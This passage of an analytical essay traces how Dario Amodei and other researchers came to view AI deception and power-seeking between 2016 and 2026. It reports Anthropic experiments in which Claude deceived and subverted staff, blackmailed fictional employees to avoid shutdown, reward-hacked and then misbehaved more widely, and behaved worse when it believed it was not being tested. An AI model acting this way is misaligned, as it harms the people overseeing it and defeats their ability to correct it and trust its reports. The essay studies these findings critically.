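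This is good evidence that Amodei could have sincerely doubted the drive arguments in 2016. By 2026 he didn't need to appear sceptical to keep his colleagues' respect. Warnings like his had become so familiar that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei attributed his distrust of such theorising to "over a decade" of dealing with messy AI systems, which would include when he wrote "Concrete Problems". The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, criticised parts of the essay but found it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work".

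There are reasons to be cautious about using Amodei's later views to explain the 2016 paper. His objection about personalities depends on language models that nobody had in 2016, so it can't have been his reason then. He also runs a company that builds powerful AI, and it would be awkward for him to agree that building it leads inevitably to disaster. He now rejects inevitability but still thinks the danger deserves research, so doubts about the strongest form of the argument would better explain why he didn't endorse it in 2016 than why the paper had no section on power-seeking.

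### Experiments on Claude

In the 2026 essay, Amodei could now cite several tests that Anthropic had run on Claude, its AI model, instead of relying on thought experiments. In one, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it responded to instructions from the company's employees with deception and subversion. In another, they told Claude it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown button. Models from other leading developers often did the same.

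The blackmail resembles a case that "Concrete Problems" mentions in one sentence, in which an agent has an incentive to coerce the person who controls its reward. It also seems to support Omohundro's argument, since the model acted to stay on. But we can't tell from the test why the model did this. It might have worked out that it could not finish its task once it was off, or it might have been imitating the many stories in which a threatened computer fights back.

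Another experiment is relevant to whether deception follows from the original five problems. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and then began misbehaving in other destructive ways. Amodei interprets this as Claude having concluded that it was a "bad person". When the researchers instead told the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments, the wider misbehaviour did not occur. Reward hacking therefore did lead to something worse, as Amodei had predicted in 2016, but only when the model had been told not to cheat. The 2016 paper gave no reason to expect that the instructions would make this difference.

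Critics say such experiments are artificial and practically trap the model into behaving badly. Amodei replied that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which people will recognise only afterwards, and that the cheating experiment used Anthropic's real training environments. His reply is a reasonable defence of studying these behaviours, but it doesn't show how common they are outside the laboratory, and the evidence comes from a company describing its own product.

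The later findings closest to the 2016 paper come from testing. Amodei and colleagues had worried that a capable agent might see through a trip wire, and in tests before its release, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was able to recognise that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse. Nobody could have run this experiment in 2016, because it needs both a model with some notion of being tested and a way to change that notion from outside.

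### What the order of events supports

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Christiano describes influence-seeking systems to readers worried about AI |
| June 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues name deceptive alignment |
| 2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Schulman and Steinhardt's joint paper covers deception and mentions power-seeking |
| January 2022 | Steinhardt examines deceptive alignment on his blog |
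| January 2026 | Amodei describes deception and blackmail by Claude, and still doubts the general case for power-seeking |

Schulman and Steinhardt returned to the subject before it was fully respectable. Their lead author still thought that talk of AGI was a "nonstarter" for most academics. Their best examples of deception were simulated organisms and a car company, rather than AI systems that deceived people on purpose.

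The new theory doesn't explain the timing very well either. Their paper explained deception as a way to win human approval, just as the 2016 robot gets its reward by hiding a mess. That explanation didn't need the work of Hubinger and colleagues, although the paper did mention the idea of a system with its own objective elsewhere.

The growth in models' capabilities fits the evidence better. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed some of the new safety problems they described to it, Hendrycks said that GPT-3 had changed his thinking, and Steinhardt said that emergent behaviour had reduced his scepticism. These statements agree, but they come from two people who worked together closely. GPT-3 could also have made the rest of the field more willing to listen.

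Christiano is the exception, because he returned to the subject before GPT-3. He evidently didn't need to see a more capable model to think influence-seeking was worth writing about. In March 2019 he had a sympathetic forum and no co-authors to persuade, but he had also had both before June 2016.
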